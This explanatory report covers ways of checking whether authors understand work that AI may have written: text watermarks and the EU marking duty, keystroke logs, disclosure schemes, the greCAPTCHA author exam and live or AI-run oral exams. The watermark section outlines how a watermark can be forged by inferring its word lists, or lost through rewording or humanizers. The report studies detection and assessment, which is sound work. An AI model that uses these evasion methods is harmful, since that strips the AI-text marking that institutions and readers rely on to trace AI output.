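A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the text may be short, reworded, or from a model that adds no watermark. Even when the text is unedited, textGrain would still miss about one in twenty 300-word psychology passages written by ChatGPT.

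### Forging a watermark, and disputing one

Someone can make it look as if an author used AI without cracking the watermarking scheme. He can ask Claude to rewrite her essay and circulate the result under her name. The watermark would be genuine, but readers could wrongly conclude from it that she had used AI. The same mistake can arise innocently when one co-author runs the whole manuscript through a model just before submission and tells nobody.

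Writing marked text without using the model is harder, but still possible even when the key is secret. Someone who collects a lot of output from a model with green lists can find which words follow "the" more often than in ordinary English, and so work out part of the list. This is easiest when each list depends on one previous word. Using more previous words makes the pattern harder to copy but, as the arithmetic above shows, also makes the mark easier to lose in editing. A model trained on watermarked text can also pick up a detectable trace of the pattern, so a positive result doesn't necessarily mean that the company's own model wrote the words.

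A person accused of using AI can do little to check the result of a watermark test. ArentFox Schiff notes that only the company with the key can run its test, and that nobody else can confirm the result. OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. A public test would also help people reword a text until the test no longer detected the watermark. But a university that uses a private test should at least give the student the passage tested, the score and the cutoff, and ask the company how often the test flags unwatermarked writing of that length and on that subject. The test can't connect the text to the student's account, since neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's watermark identifies a user.

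### The marking duty in EU law

Companies had commercial reasons to avoid watermarking. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped earlier plans for a watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use it less if it had one. The EU's AI Act removed much of that choice. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial.

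The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* describes a transition period for systems already on the market. That period seems to have ended on 2 December, since BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives that date for the start of compulsory marking.

A code of practice sets out how companies can meet the duty. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the section for providers. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield who co-chaired the drafting, rejects the complaint that watermarks spoil AI writing. According to Uuk's (2026) summary of her reply in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, quality suffers only in very short texts, and the threshold, which was discussed with major providers, is 200 tokens, or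 about 150 words. Many emails and some abstracts are shorter than that.

The marking duty falls on the companies. It doesn't require students to say they used ChatGPT, and it doesn't make AI use an offence in a course that allows it. Its main benefit to schools so far is that Anthropic lets educational organizations apply for its test under the code.

### Drafts, keystrokes and authorship reports

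A version history is a series of saved copies of a document, usually with the time of each change and the name of the account that made it. A keystroke record is much more detailed and can include every key press, deletion and pause. Some writing tools turn such records into an authorship report, which sorts the finished text into passages that the author typed, pasted or generated with the tool's own AI. Unlike a watermark, these records don't depend on which model someone used, but they require the author to have worked from the start in a program that keeps them.

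Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions consider the drafting history alongside any detector flag, and sanction a student only when a human judges that the student did not put in appropriate effort. Investigators also relied heavily on drafts and timestamps when they cleared the winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes. A history in which an argument changes direction over three weeks is good evidence in the author's favor, because it would have taken a lot of work to invent.

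The lack of such a history is much weaker evidence against her. Suppose the version history of the bus report shows 1,900 words appearing at 21:14 on the last evening. The student may have pasted them from a chatbot, or from a notes app she used at the clinic, which had no internet connection. An authorship report would label the passage "pasted" in both cases. The teacher should ask for the earlier file before drawing a conclusion.

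Retyping causes the opposite error. At 40 words a minute, the student could copy those 1,900 words from her phone in under 50 minutes, and the report would correctly label all of them as typed. Her typing rhythm might reveal the copying. *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on older research that describes writers as moving repeatedly between planning, drafting and revising, whereas someone copying a text has little reason to go back. But a person who works from a detailed handwritten draft also types steadily from beginning to end, and software can simulate pauses and corrections.

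The essay warns that people can fabricate process records, and advises teachers to compare them with a live explanation or practical performance. It argues from published literature and didn't test any logging tool, so it gives no error rates. A school that wants to rely on authorship reports needs to know how often they are wrong about honest students who paste from their own notes, and about dishonest students who retype AI text. A vendor's evidence that its software counts keystrokes accurately doesn't establish either error rate.

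These records also reduce the author's privacy. A keystroke log can preserve text she deleted, such as a patient's name or a rude remark about her supervisor. It shows when she works and how long she pauses, and slow or irregular typing may reflect an injury or a disability. *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment* makes a similar point about remote exam monitoring, which can expose a student's home and penalize people with shared rooms, anxiety or poor connections. Karr and colleagues remind institutions to follow data protection rules before they upload students' confidential work to outside services. It is less intrusive to let the author keep her own record and show the relevant part if a question comes up, but she can then choose what to leave out.

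Even a complete and honest record of how a text was written is weak evidence that its author understands it. Suppose the doctoral student who wrote her own methods section used a word processor that logged everything. She worked on the section in three sessions over two weeks, pasted nothing, deleted 1,100 characters and twice rewrote the sentence that names her statistical test. She used no AI and copied nothing from a second screen. But when asked what would make that test the wrong choice, she can say only that the lab always uses it. A more detailed log would not contain the missing reason, and she did not learn it by typing the section herself.

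### Asking authors to disclose

The easiest way to learn how someone used AI is to ask. A yes-or-no box isn't much use when nearly everyone would tick it. A more useful statement covers what the author gave the model, what she asked for and what she did with the answer. For section three of the bus report, it might read: "I gave Claude my notes and the regression table and asked for a results section. I rewrote the second paragraph and checked each figure against the table." The teacher could compare this with the department's rules without using a detector.

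Whether AI help is acceptable depends on the skill the assignment tests. *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment* gives the example of AI help with grammar, which may be reasonable in a molecular biology assignment on interpreting data but inappropriate in one on scientific writing. A disclosure form that lists tasks such as translation, grammar, outlining and analysis lets the teacher make that distinction.

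*Assessing students' academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (Martins, 2026) describes a detailed disclosure system from a writing course at Lund University in Sweden. In short assignments, students put text copied from AI in bold and AI text they have meaningfully revised in italics. They leave their own words unmarked and add comments on what they changed and why. For longer work, they attach an appendix with the prompts, the model's raw text and a note on how they checked and edited it. Students lose marks for concealing AI use, but not for using AI or avoiding it.

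It is hard to know how often people comply with such rules, because those who conceal their AI use aren't counted. Many of Shen and Tamkin's pilot participants used AI despite being told not to, even though no grade was at stake. *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2026 review by Pérez-Pérez and colleagues, which found that requirements are often vague and that institutions frequently don't verify disclosures. It also cites work by Kirsanov and colleagues suggesting that unclear rules and fear of penalties discourage students from disclosing AI use.

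Students may lose fewer marks by hiding AI drafting than by declaring it. Suppose a department deducts 10 marks for declared AI drafting and gives zero for undeclared drafting it discovers. A student expects 65 marks. If she also uses a humanizer, her chance of being caught may be about 4%, roughly the share of humanized abstracts that detectors still flagged in Karr's experiment. She would then lose 0.04 × 65, or 2.6 marks on average, by staying silent, and 10 by declaring the drafting. The department would have to catch more than 15% of silent students before she would lose fewer marks by declaring it. Many students are honest even when it lowers their marks, but a rule like this penalizes them for it.

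Students at Lund lose no marks for labelling their text honestly, so even a small chance of being caught gives them a reason to do so. Martins relies on this incentive but admits that a student can still lie. He also meets his students every week in seminars of five to seven, where he gets to know how they write and they find it harder to keep up a lie. The method might therefore work less well in a lecture course of 300. His article is a teacher's account of his own course and doesn't report how many students mislabelled their text.

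Disclosing AI use can still hurt an author even when there is no formal penalty. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage significantly less with media once they know AI generated it. An author may reasonably expect a reviewer to react the same way. Journals could reduce that risk by showing the disclosure to the editor but withholding it from reviewers until they submit their reports.

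In the Lund seminars, students bring their drafts and the model's output, and trace a paragraph from its first version to its last. For teachers who can't do this every week, Martins suggests one conversation per term in which each student chooses a paragraph and explains how it developed. The teacher would learn more by choosing the paragraph herself, since students will probably avoid the ones they don't understand.

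## Writing questions about the author's own work

A teacher who picks the paragraph still has to think of a question about it. "What is this section about?" is too easy, because anyone who has read the section once can answer it. A journal with hundreds of submissions doesn't have enough people who know each subject well enough to write better questions. Some researchers therefore have a language model write a separate exam for each submission. The best-documented exam of this kind for research papers is greCAPTCHA, which Payan and colleagues built to measure an author's ability to verify her work. Its name combines the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate schools, with the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

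### From contribution statement to graded report

The author first submits her manuscript with a statement of what she contributed. The student with the bus report might write, "I cleaned the clinic's records, chose the comparison villages and ran the regression. My supervisor interviewed the nurses." She should get questions about the regression and none about the interviews.

An author could make her exam easier by claiming less of the work. A journal can guard against this by reading all the co-authors' statements together. If nobody claims the regression, the editor can ask why before anyone takes an exam.

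Next, a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol in the prototype) reads the manuscript and the statement and writes the questions, each with a rubric that lists the points a good answer must contain and the marks each point earns. The institution decides how many questions of each type to ask, how long the author has and what she may consult.

The author then types her answers under supervision, because a chatbot with the manuscript could probably answer many of the questions. Payan and colleagues suggest testing centres, sessions at conferences, or monitored home exams like those Duolingo offers for English. The author can consult the manuscript during the exam, so she relies less on memory, but a question the manuscript answers doesn't test her understanding.

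Finally, the model marks the answers against the rubrics and compiles a report for the institution. The report includes the total score, the score for each question, the answers, the rubric points each answer earned, and feedback. The answers are the most useful part, because an editor can use them to judge whether the marks were fair.

### Four types of question

**Altered-fact questions** ask the author to pick the true version of a claim from several options. One example from Payan and colleagues asks which of four attitude scales in a paper had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a scale's items agree. Payan and colleagues tell the model to choose a fact that appears only once in the paper and to change a number or what the number refers to. They don't let it simply change "improves" to "degrades", because that is too easy to spot.

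**Unstated reasons.** The author justifies a decision that the paper reports but doesn't explain, such as a cutoff, an excluded group or a statistical test chosen over an obvious alternative. In the example, participants in a study saw scenarios without sensors before those with sensors, and the order was shuffled only within each block. The author has to justify the fixed order and explain how it limits the interpretation of the results.

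**Background concepts.** The author explains a concept the paper relies on but never defines, then says why it matters there. The example asks about the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. The instructions require a concept that a specific decision or claim in the paper depends on, so a term mentioned only in passing doesn't qualify.

**Conditions for failure.** The author names a realistic situation in which the method or main finding would fail, and explains how. The explanation counts for more than the choice of situation. In the example, learners preferred hints from a computer system to help from a teacher, and the author is asked when that preference might weaken or reverse. Limitations that the paper already lists get no credit, and neither do remarks that would fit any paper, such as "the sample is small".

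The last three types correspond fairly well to explaining a work, defending its choices and extending it to a new case, but the first doesn't. It resembles the errors that Oertel and colleagues planted in people's code, except that those errors made the program misbehave, so a programmer could find them by reasoning. An author can't work out by reasoning that a Cronbach's alpha was 0.82, and has to remember the number or look it up.

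### Weak and strong questions about one abstract

Suppose the student turns her bus report into a paper with this abstract:

> A free weekday bus began serving a rural clinic in March. Over the following year, we compared monthly visits from six villages on the route with those from eight off it. We excluded emergency visits. A regression adjusted for each village's distance from the clinic and the age of its residents, with standard errors clustered by village. The service raised attendance by 11% (95% confidence interval 3% to 19%), which suggests that free transport can increase the use of rural clinics.

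An examiner could ask a weak or a strong question of each type:

| Type | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Altered facts | Did attendance rise or fall in villages on the route? | In which age group did attendance rise least: under 5, 5 to 17, 18 to 64, or 65 and over? |
| Unstated reasons | Why did you study a free bus? | Why did you exclude emergency visits? |
| Background concepts | What is a regression? | Why could the confidence interval mislead readers if you had not clustered by village? |
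| Conditions for failure | What are the limitations of your study? | When could this comparison show an increase even if the bus brought nobody to the clinic? |

Anyone can answer the first weak question from the abstract. The strong version works only if the paper reports the age groups in one place, and even then someone other than the author, with the paper open, could find the right row of the table in half a minute.

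The introduction to almost any paper explains why its topic matters, so the student can answer the second weak question by paraphrasing it. The abstract, however, gives no reason for excluding emergency visits. The student might answer that an ambulance collects emergency patients whether or not there is a bus, so counting them would only make the comparison less clear. If a coding agent made the exclusion and she never noticed it, she will probably give a vague answer about cleaning the data.

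Anyone who has taken a statistics course can say what a regression is, but to answer the question about clustering, the student must connect a general idea to her own data. The number of visits from one village tends to be similar in June and July, so 168 monthly figures from 14 villages contain less information than figures from 168 separate villages would. Without clustering, the interval would probably be too narrow. A very good student might add that 14 villages are rather few for clustering to work well.

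The last strong question is the hardest to answer with a stock phrase. A good answer might be that the council ran the bus along the only paved road, where villagers already visited the clinic more often. Adjusting for distance would not remove that difference. A student who answers "if a new doctor arrived" names a real event but misses the point, because a new doctor would attract patients from all 14 villages.

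The rubric needs as much care as the question. For background concepts, greCAPTCHA's instructions assign 70 marks to the elements of the explanation and 30 to the connection to the paper. A rubric for the clustering question might give 35 marks for saying that visits from the same village are similar, 35 for saying that ignoring this makes the interval too narrow, and 30 for mentioning the 14 villages. It should also rule out near misses, such as saying that clustering sorts similar villages into groups, which describes a different technique with a similar name. But a strict marker using this rubric would give only 30 out of 100 to a student who types "because I really have 14 data points, not 168", even though she has understood the problem.

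### Bloom's taxonomy and VivaBuddy

Both greCAPTCHA and VivaBuddy, the AI viva from the University of Technology Sydney, take their question types from the revised Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use to plan lessons and exams. Its six levels are remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create, according to *Why the questions are designed the way they are*, a help page for the teaching software FeedbackFruits.

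A student remembers the bus paper's result if she can give the figure of 11%, and understands it if she can explain it in ordinary words. She applies it if she can work out that a village with 200 expected visits would have had about 222 with the bus. Analyzing might mean separating the effect of the bus from the effect of distance, and evaluating might mean judging whether eight villages off the route make a fair comparison. Creating could mean designing a study to settle the doubt about the paved road.

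How demanding a question is depends on the text as well as on the wording. "Why did you exclude emergency visits?" sounds as if it requires evaluation, but if the text gives the reason, the student only has to find it. An examiner who classifies questions by their verbs will therefore overestimate how demanding some of them are.

According to UTS CIC, VivaBuddy can write questions in five formats, which its developers map to the six levels. Payan and colleagues instead use the part of the taxonomy that sorts knowledge into kinds. Their questions are meant to test factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge, which roughly means what the paper reports, how its ideas fit together, and how and when to use its methods. Questions at different levels would help a teacher see how far a student's understanding goes, while an editor would learn more from questions on different kinds of knowledge,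 which would help show which part of a paper an author can't explain.

The two tools also have different uses. VivaBuddy generates questions about any text a student submits, gives feedback at the end, and then lets the student discuss the answers with it. Its developers intend it first for drafts, and possibly for graded work later. An unfair mark on a draft does the student little harm, so errors that would be serious in an exam can be acceptable in a practice tool.

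UTS CIC describes VivaBuddy as partly a text comprehension test, and that part is open to Downes's objection about mere restatement. No comparison yet shows how well VivaBuddy's scores distinguish students who understand their drafts from those who don't, and students had not yet evaluated the prototype when UTS CIC described it.

### How 31 researchers scored

Payan and colleagues tested greCAPTCHA on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh: 18 doctoral students, 8 postdocs or equivalent, 4 master's students and a professor. Each participant answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about a paper they had no part in, with two questions of each type per paper. They had 15 minutes per paper, or less than two minutes per question. Roughly half started with their own paper.

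To choose the unfamiliar papers, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol suggest five little-known preprints for each participant and picked the one that looked best. About half the participants got a paper close to their own field, and the rest got one from a distant field. Participants received their paper by email the day before but did not know exactly what the system was for.

The average scores, out of 100, differed a lot between question types:

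| Question type | Own paper | Unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|
| Altered facts (multiple choice) | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Background concepts | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Unstated reasons | 36.8 | 14.5 |
| Conditions for failure | 34.5 | 5.7 |
| All questions | 49.7 | 27.2 |

The total score separated authors' own papers from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90. Removing the multiple-choice questions raised the AUC to 0.934. On their own, those questions had an AUC of 0.595, not much better than guessing.

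Participants said they could search the document for the answers. Almost two-thirds of the points they earned on unfamiliar papers came from multiple choice. They did slightly better on their own papers, mostly because they skipped or didn't reach more questions on the unfamiliar ones. Of the questions they answered, they got 53 of 60 right on their own papers and 44 of 51 on unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues recommend dropping multiple-choice questions, and a teacher who writes questions by hand should probably do the same.

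The questions about failure separated the two groups most sharply, but they were also hard for real authors, who scored zero on 25 of the 62 about their own papers. Across the three written types, authors averaged about 38 out of 100. A school that set its pass mark at 50 or 60 would fail most of them.

Payan and colleagues put the best false positive rate at around 20%, or about six of the 31 authors. They compare this with how often expert reviewers disagree about the relative ranking of papers, which is a quarter to a third of the time. The comparison does little to show whether 20% is acceptable, because two reviewers can disagree about a ranking without either being wrong.

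A false positive rate also means little without the share of non-authors that the same cutoff catches. With an AUC of 0.90, a cutoff with a 20% false positive rate could catch as few as half of the non-authors. If the scores of authors and non-authors followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 83%.

Some of the false positives may reflect real gaps in understanding. The researchers counted a test as a false positive if someone who had written the paper scored like someone who hadn't, but people can contribute to a paper without understanding all of it. One doctoral student scored zero on the background questions about their own paper and admitted to not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with, so the exam had correctly detected a gap.

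Other low scores are harder to interpret. Three junior researchers did worse on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues think this probably shows a real lack of understanding, but one of the three, who scored 22.9, protested about an answer the system had rejected: "I made this up myself, I made this myself!" We can't tell how many of the low scores were errors without an independent judgment of what each author understood.

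### Knowledge of the field

Payan and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between participants who got an unfamiliar paper from their own field and those who got one from a distant field (p = 0.437). They conclude that greCAPTCHA is more than a "field detector", a test that an expert could do well on just by knowing the field.

The data are still consistent with a fairly large effect, though. Only 16 participants got a paper from their own field. They scored about 3 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 13 points higher. An advantage of 13 points would be more than half the average gap between own and unfamiliar papers. Payan and colleagues argue that the sample was large enough because it revealed clear differences between own and unfamiliar papers for every question type. Those differences were easier to detect, however,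 because they were large and each participant took both tests.

Participants tended to score higher on background concepts within their field. The clearest individual case is a doctoral student who scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper and 53.1 on their own after five minutes of preparation. The student recognized the unfamiliar paper as relevant to their research, and scored 76 on its failure questions but 45 on those about their own paper.

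That result would be a false negative only if the editor wanted to know whether the student had worked on the paper. An editor checking whether someone can assess a paper's claims might be happy with it, since this student apparently could.

### Complaints about the questions and marking

Participants mostly liked the idea but disliked the marking. In interviews after the test, 23 of the 31 said they were unsure how much detail their answers needed. One didn't know whether to write for a student in an introductory course or for a professor. Another explained everything as if to someone with little technical background. Participants with the same knowledge could therefore get different marks, depending on how much detail they guessed was needed.

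Sixteen participants disagreed with some of their marks, while eight said they agreed. Several said the system followed its rubric too strictly, and one thought a human reader would be more charitable. Payan and colleagues blame the rubrics more than the questions for the false positives. The time limit may also have contributed, since three participants ran out of time on their own papers and averaged only 10.4.

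Twenty-one participants mentioned unclear wording. Some questions combined several loosely related parts, so people spent limited time working out what to answer. The published examples have this fault too. The one about the Mann-Whitney test asks what the test does, what it assumes and why it matters for the paper.

Payan and colleagues propose several repairs:

- Tell authors at the start how much detail to give, and write the questions and rubrics to match.
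- Ask about one thing at a time, in short sentences.
- Put everything the rubric rewards into the question, so that an author who answers exactly what it asks can get full marks.
- Give credit for correct answers that the rubric didn't anticipate.
- Allow more time and ask more questions.

The third and fourth repairs conflict slightly. If a question mentions everything in its rubric, a weak candidate can also see what to write about. A marker who is free to credit unexpected answers can recognize the student with "14 data points", but may also be impressed by a fluent answer that contains nothing specific. The original instructions forbid marks for fluency, and any looser rubric should keep that rule.

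Payan and colleagues also suggest a more radical change, scoring answers by how likely it is that the author understands the paper, regardless of the rubric. An author who misreads a question can still show a good grasp of the work in a wrong answer. Such a score would be closer to what an editor wants to know but harder for an author to challenge, because the report would no longer list the exact points she had missed.

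Three participants got questions about parts that a co-author had handled. One had developed the theory and couldn't explain a practical choice in the implementation. This participant said, "I should go ask my co-author why he did it this way", which is what an author is expected to do under ICMJE's authorship rules. Another had written the implementation without knowing the reasons for some of the metrics.

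Better contribution statements would prevent some of these questions. The participants hadn't known that their statements would determine what an exam could cover, so an institution should explain this on the form. Payan and colleagues would also let authors reply "I didn't work on this part" a limited number of times, so that no one could avoid everything difficult. An editor could also check whether a co-author's statement covers each part the author declined.

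Sixteen participants thought some questions were irrelevant. One said that essentially nobody else could answer a particular question about an algorithm, but that the detail "doesn't really matter for any of the big conclusions". Payan and colleagues defend such questions because obscure details can help distinguish authors from other people.

That is a good reason to ask them if the aim is to find out who did the work, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure the capacity to verify. Suppose the bus student remembers that she stored the village names in capitals because two clerks spelled them differently. This is good evidence that she cleaned the data, but it hardly shows that she can judge the 11%. An examiner testing understanding should prefer to ask about details that could change the conclusion, such as the exclusion of emergency visits, even if a knowledgeable outsider could sometimes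 explain them too.

### The missing comparison

The experiment's most serious limit is that nobody in the comparison group had delegated a paper to AI, put their name on it and then prepared to defend it. Nine of the 31 participants spent no time on the unfamiliar paper, and the median preparation time was five minutes, whereas an author whose publication depended on the exam could spend weeks preparing.

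She would also start with some knowledge, because to get a paper from a model she would usually have to choose a topic, describe what she wanted and look at the result. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found errors about twice as fast in code they had written with a model as in unseen code, and only somewhat more slowly than in code they had written alone. A study that compared only self-written code with unseen code would have made gaps in understanding look much easier to detect than they are among people who used AI.

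The same could easily happen with papers. If people who had delegated a paper and then studied it scored halfway between greCAPTCHA's two groups, and each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, the AUC would fall from 0.90 to about 0.74. No one has measured how such people score.

A few participants did prepare for the unfamiliar paper. A master's student asked an AI to walk them through it, spent ten minutes preparing, and scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. A postdoc spent half an hour on a paper close to their field and scored 8.4. The participant who prepared longest, for an hour, scored higher on an unfamiliar astrophysics paper than on their own machine learning paper, but they had left their research area for industry and lost points to a typo made under time pressure. These cases suggest that a quick summary from a chatbot is poor preparation, but we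 can't infer from them what two weeks of work would achieve.

Twelve participants thought it would be hard to prepare for the exam without having written the paper. But they took it without warning, and future candidates will know what to expect. Payan and colleagues have published the code and the instructions for generating questions, so outsiders can inspect the method, and an author can generate practice exams from her own manuscript and have a model draft the answers. She may learn the paper properly this way, as Payan and colleagues hope, or she may only memorize thirty good answers. If a written exam then repeated one of the questions she had practiced, she would get full marks. A follow-up question that asks her to go one step beyond her answer would be a better check. Several participants also wanted that kind of exchange, though their reason was that it would let them clarify what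 they meant.

In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announces that from January 2027, some authors will have to take a greCAPTCHA interview before their papers get full review. Nihar Shah, one of the system's four designers, is also an editor-in-chief of the journal. Earlier in 2026, when ten submissions were headed for rejection, he invited their authors to discuss them. TMLR reports that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers.

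Authors like these may know their papers little better than the strangers in the experiment did, so the AUC of 0.90 could be a reasonable guide to how well the exam will identify them. It may become a worse guide once authors expect to be questioned and start to prepare. TMLR can't measure that change from the scores alone, because it won't know which authors delegated their papers. Researchers could measure it by paying people to produce a paper with an AI agent, giving them two weeks to study it, and offering a bonus to anyone who scores as well as a real author.

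## Questioning the author live

greCAPTCHA fixes all its questions before the author has answered any of them. An examiner who questions an author live, in speech or in a typed chat, can choose each question in light of the last answer. She can also ask the author to change or extend the work on the spot. Both make it harder to get by on prepared answers. They also mean that no two authors sit the same exam, so the results are harder to compare.

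### A prepared answer and two follow-ups

Suppose the public health student had a chatbot write the bus report, then prepared for her oral exam with thirty likely questions and answers it drafted. Her teacher happens to begin with one of the thirty and asks why she compared villages on the route with villages off it. "Because attendance might have changed that year anyway," she says. "The villages off the route show what would have happened without the bus." This is a very good answer. The teacher asks what else might have changed attendance, and the student suggests a bad flu season, which would have sent people from all the villages to the clinic.

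The teacher asks, "Now suppose some people from the villages off the route walked to the nearest stop and took the bus. Would your 11% be too high or too low?" The student replies that this would introduce bias and that she would need a larger sample. She is right about the bias but doesn't say which direction it goes, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. If people in the comparison villages also used the bus, their attendance would rise too. The gap between the two groups would shrink, so 11% would be too low.

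Someone who understood the first answer could work this out, because that answer already includes the purpose of the comparison villages. The first follow-up only required an example, which the student could supply from general knowledge, but for the second she had to apply her own reasoning to a case she hadn't prepared. One bad answer could still come from nerves, so before concluding anything, the teacher should try another case, such as a rival clinic opening near the villages off the route.

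People who run live exams tend to think that no one can beat this kind of questioning by rehearsing. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, argue that a scripted answer fails within one or two follow-ups, and that a student who rehearses until she can handle any follow-up has learned the material. The second claim is persuasive as long as the questions range widely, but nobody has tested the first on students who delegate their work and then prepare hard.

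Some adaptive exams don't press the student in this way. After each answer, the AI examiner at Bar-Ilan gives a score from 1 to 5, where 3 means the student described what the code does and 5 means she also explained why. A score of 4 or more makes the next question harder, and 2.5 or less makes it easier. But each question opens a new topic, so the examiner never returns to a weak answer. A student who had prepared good first answers would never face a follow-up like the question about people walking to the bus stop.

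### Questions about the code, and changes to it

Programming teachers had reason to question students about their own code even before ChatGPT, because a student can pass automated tests by trial and error or with a template she barely understands. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) proposed in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* that once a student's program passes its tests, the system should generate questions from the code and ask the student to answer them. According to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), such questions can cover anything from syntax to design decisions.

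*Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023) reports on a multiple-choice version. About 15% of students who had already completed a first programming course gave wrong answers to simple questions about their own programs, about the same share as among complete novices. Some of them may have understood the program but not the terminology in the question. Repeated wrong answers are a stronger sign of poor understanding. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* cites research in which students who kept answering wrongly also had more trouble writing the programs and resorted to tinkering.

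These questions take almost no effort to ask, so a teacher can attach them to every exercise. But they don't change based on the student's answers, and a student working at home can paste both the code and the question into a chatbot.

Asking the author to change the work is a harder test. In the course that *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes, instructors interview students and may have them program a small variant of the problem or rebuild part of their solution. During the interview, students usually see only the problem statement and not their code, because someone who copied a short program can learn it quickly by reading it. *CS 1.5* (2026), a report on a combined course in programming and discrete mathematics, describes "Code Walks" in which students explain each project first to a classmate and then to a professor. These sessions often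 turned into live debugging. When the code involved a mathematical idea, such as the complexity of a recursion, the professor had the student derive the formula on a whiteboard. The few students who couldn't explain a critical part of their code came back the following week. The professors deliberately used no rubric, which suits teaching but would make a failing grade hard to defend.

Changing the data can be just as useful when the work is a written report. The teacher could delete the largest village from the bus data and ask the student to predict how the estimate and its confidence interval will change. The student would then rerun the analysis and explain any result that differs from the prediction. The prediction is the better evidence of understanding, because the student can rerun a script without knowing what it does.

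Some modification tasks don't distinguish people who understand their code from people who don't. In the web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the agent users understood their code less well than the chatbot users but were about as good at predicting the effect of a change and at extending the game. Live programming can also make a student who knows exactly what to change look weak because she types code slowly, so a teacher who wants to test understanding should let her describe the change in words.

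The main objection to live questioning is the time it takes. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of a workshop on computing assessment, lists having students modify their own homework in real time among the ideas discussed. It says the most consistent objection to live assessment was scale.

### A ten-minute defence of code without comments

Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, sets out a short oral exam for physics students who have AI write their simulations. The students submit code and plots, disclose how they used AI, and attach a five-line log of the result they predicted and the checks they ran. Engelhardt, who teaches at Francis Marion University in South Carolina, deletes all the comments from the code with an automated tool. He then meets each student for at most ten minutes, in which the student:

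1. gives a brief overview without interruption;
2. explains two or three passages of code that Engelhardt chooses;
3. explains each plot in physical terms;
4. says why anyone should believe the results.

AI-generated code usually comes with plenty of comments, which are notes in ordinary language that explain the code, so a student could seem to understand it by reading them aloud. Once the comments are removed, a student who doesn't understand the program can still translate the syntax and say that a line sets *v* equal to *v* plus *a* times *dt*, but one who does will say that the line updates the velocity and that this is where Newton's second law comes in. Engelhardt admits that a student can paste the code without comments back into a model the night before and learn the explanations. He relies more on live follow-up questions, such as which plots would change if the mass doubled.

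He scores five areas on four levels each: the code, the method, the physics, the interpretation of the results, and verification. A student must reach the "functional" level in verification to pass, however well she does elsewhere. This is because millions of people have used a standard software library and would have noticed a serious error, while nobody else has run the simulation an agent wrote for her this week, and its plots will look just as smooth if it is wrong.

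This requirement makes the defence unusual, because it tests whether the author checked the work as well as whether she understands it. The examiner can ask what happened to the total energy when the author halved the time step. She might invent an answer, so having her run one of the checks in the room would be safer.

When Engelhardt published the design in July 2026, he had not yet tried the comment stripping, the rubric or the verification requirement with students. He had held less formal ten-minute defences for one semester, in classes of three and five, and had given other oral exams for years. He says ten minutes was enough to tell whether a student could connect the concepts to her own work, but nobody else judged the same students. For a class of 15, he expects the defences to take two and a half hours per assignment, or about 28 hours over a semester with eleven assignments. A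 class of 300 would need 50 hours per assignment.

Some larger classes manage to question students live. Gecker (2026), in *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment*, reports that Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell University, has 70 students defend their problem sets in 20-minute sessions. He shares the work with teaching assistants, and they make time for it by no longer grading the written problem sets.

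### An AI-run exam at New York University

Ipeirotis and Rizakos automated both the questioning and the grading. Students in their course on managing AI products had handed in thoughtful analyses, but when questioned in class, many couldn't explain a single decision from their own work. The automated exam was the course's final for 36 students in late 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students recorded themselves on video as they talked to a synthetic voice. These conversations averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second.

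The exam had three phases, each run by a separate AI agent so that a failure in one would not spread to the next:

1. The first agent checked the student's identity. In spring 2026 a personal link did most of this job.
2. The second asked about the student's project, including its goals, data, modelling decisions and ways it could fail.
3. The third discussed one of eight real cases from the course, such as the property company Zillow's home-buying program.

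The second agent had only a summary of the project. It could ask which metric a team had used, but it couldn't check the answer against the slides or code the team had submitted. A confident student might get away with describing a sensible metric that her team never used. The Bar-Ilan examiner avoids this weakness by reading the submitted code. *AI-Driven Oral Examinations for Code Assessment* (Tregubov and Traore, 2026) describes a chat-based system at Dartmouth College that also reads the code, but it reports no results.

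Three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) then read each transcript and scored it from 0 to 4 on problem framing, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication. Each had to support its scores with quotations. Next, each model read the other two's full assessments, without knowing which models had written them, and either revised its own scores or defended them. In one exam, a model lowered its score for problem framing after another pointed out that the student had never considered second-order effects. It defended its score for risk because the student had proposed passing difficult contracts to in-house lawyers. Finally, a Claude model combined the assessments into a grade out of 20.

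| | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
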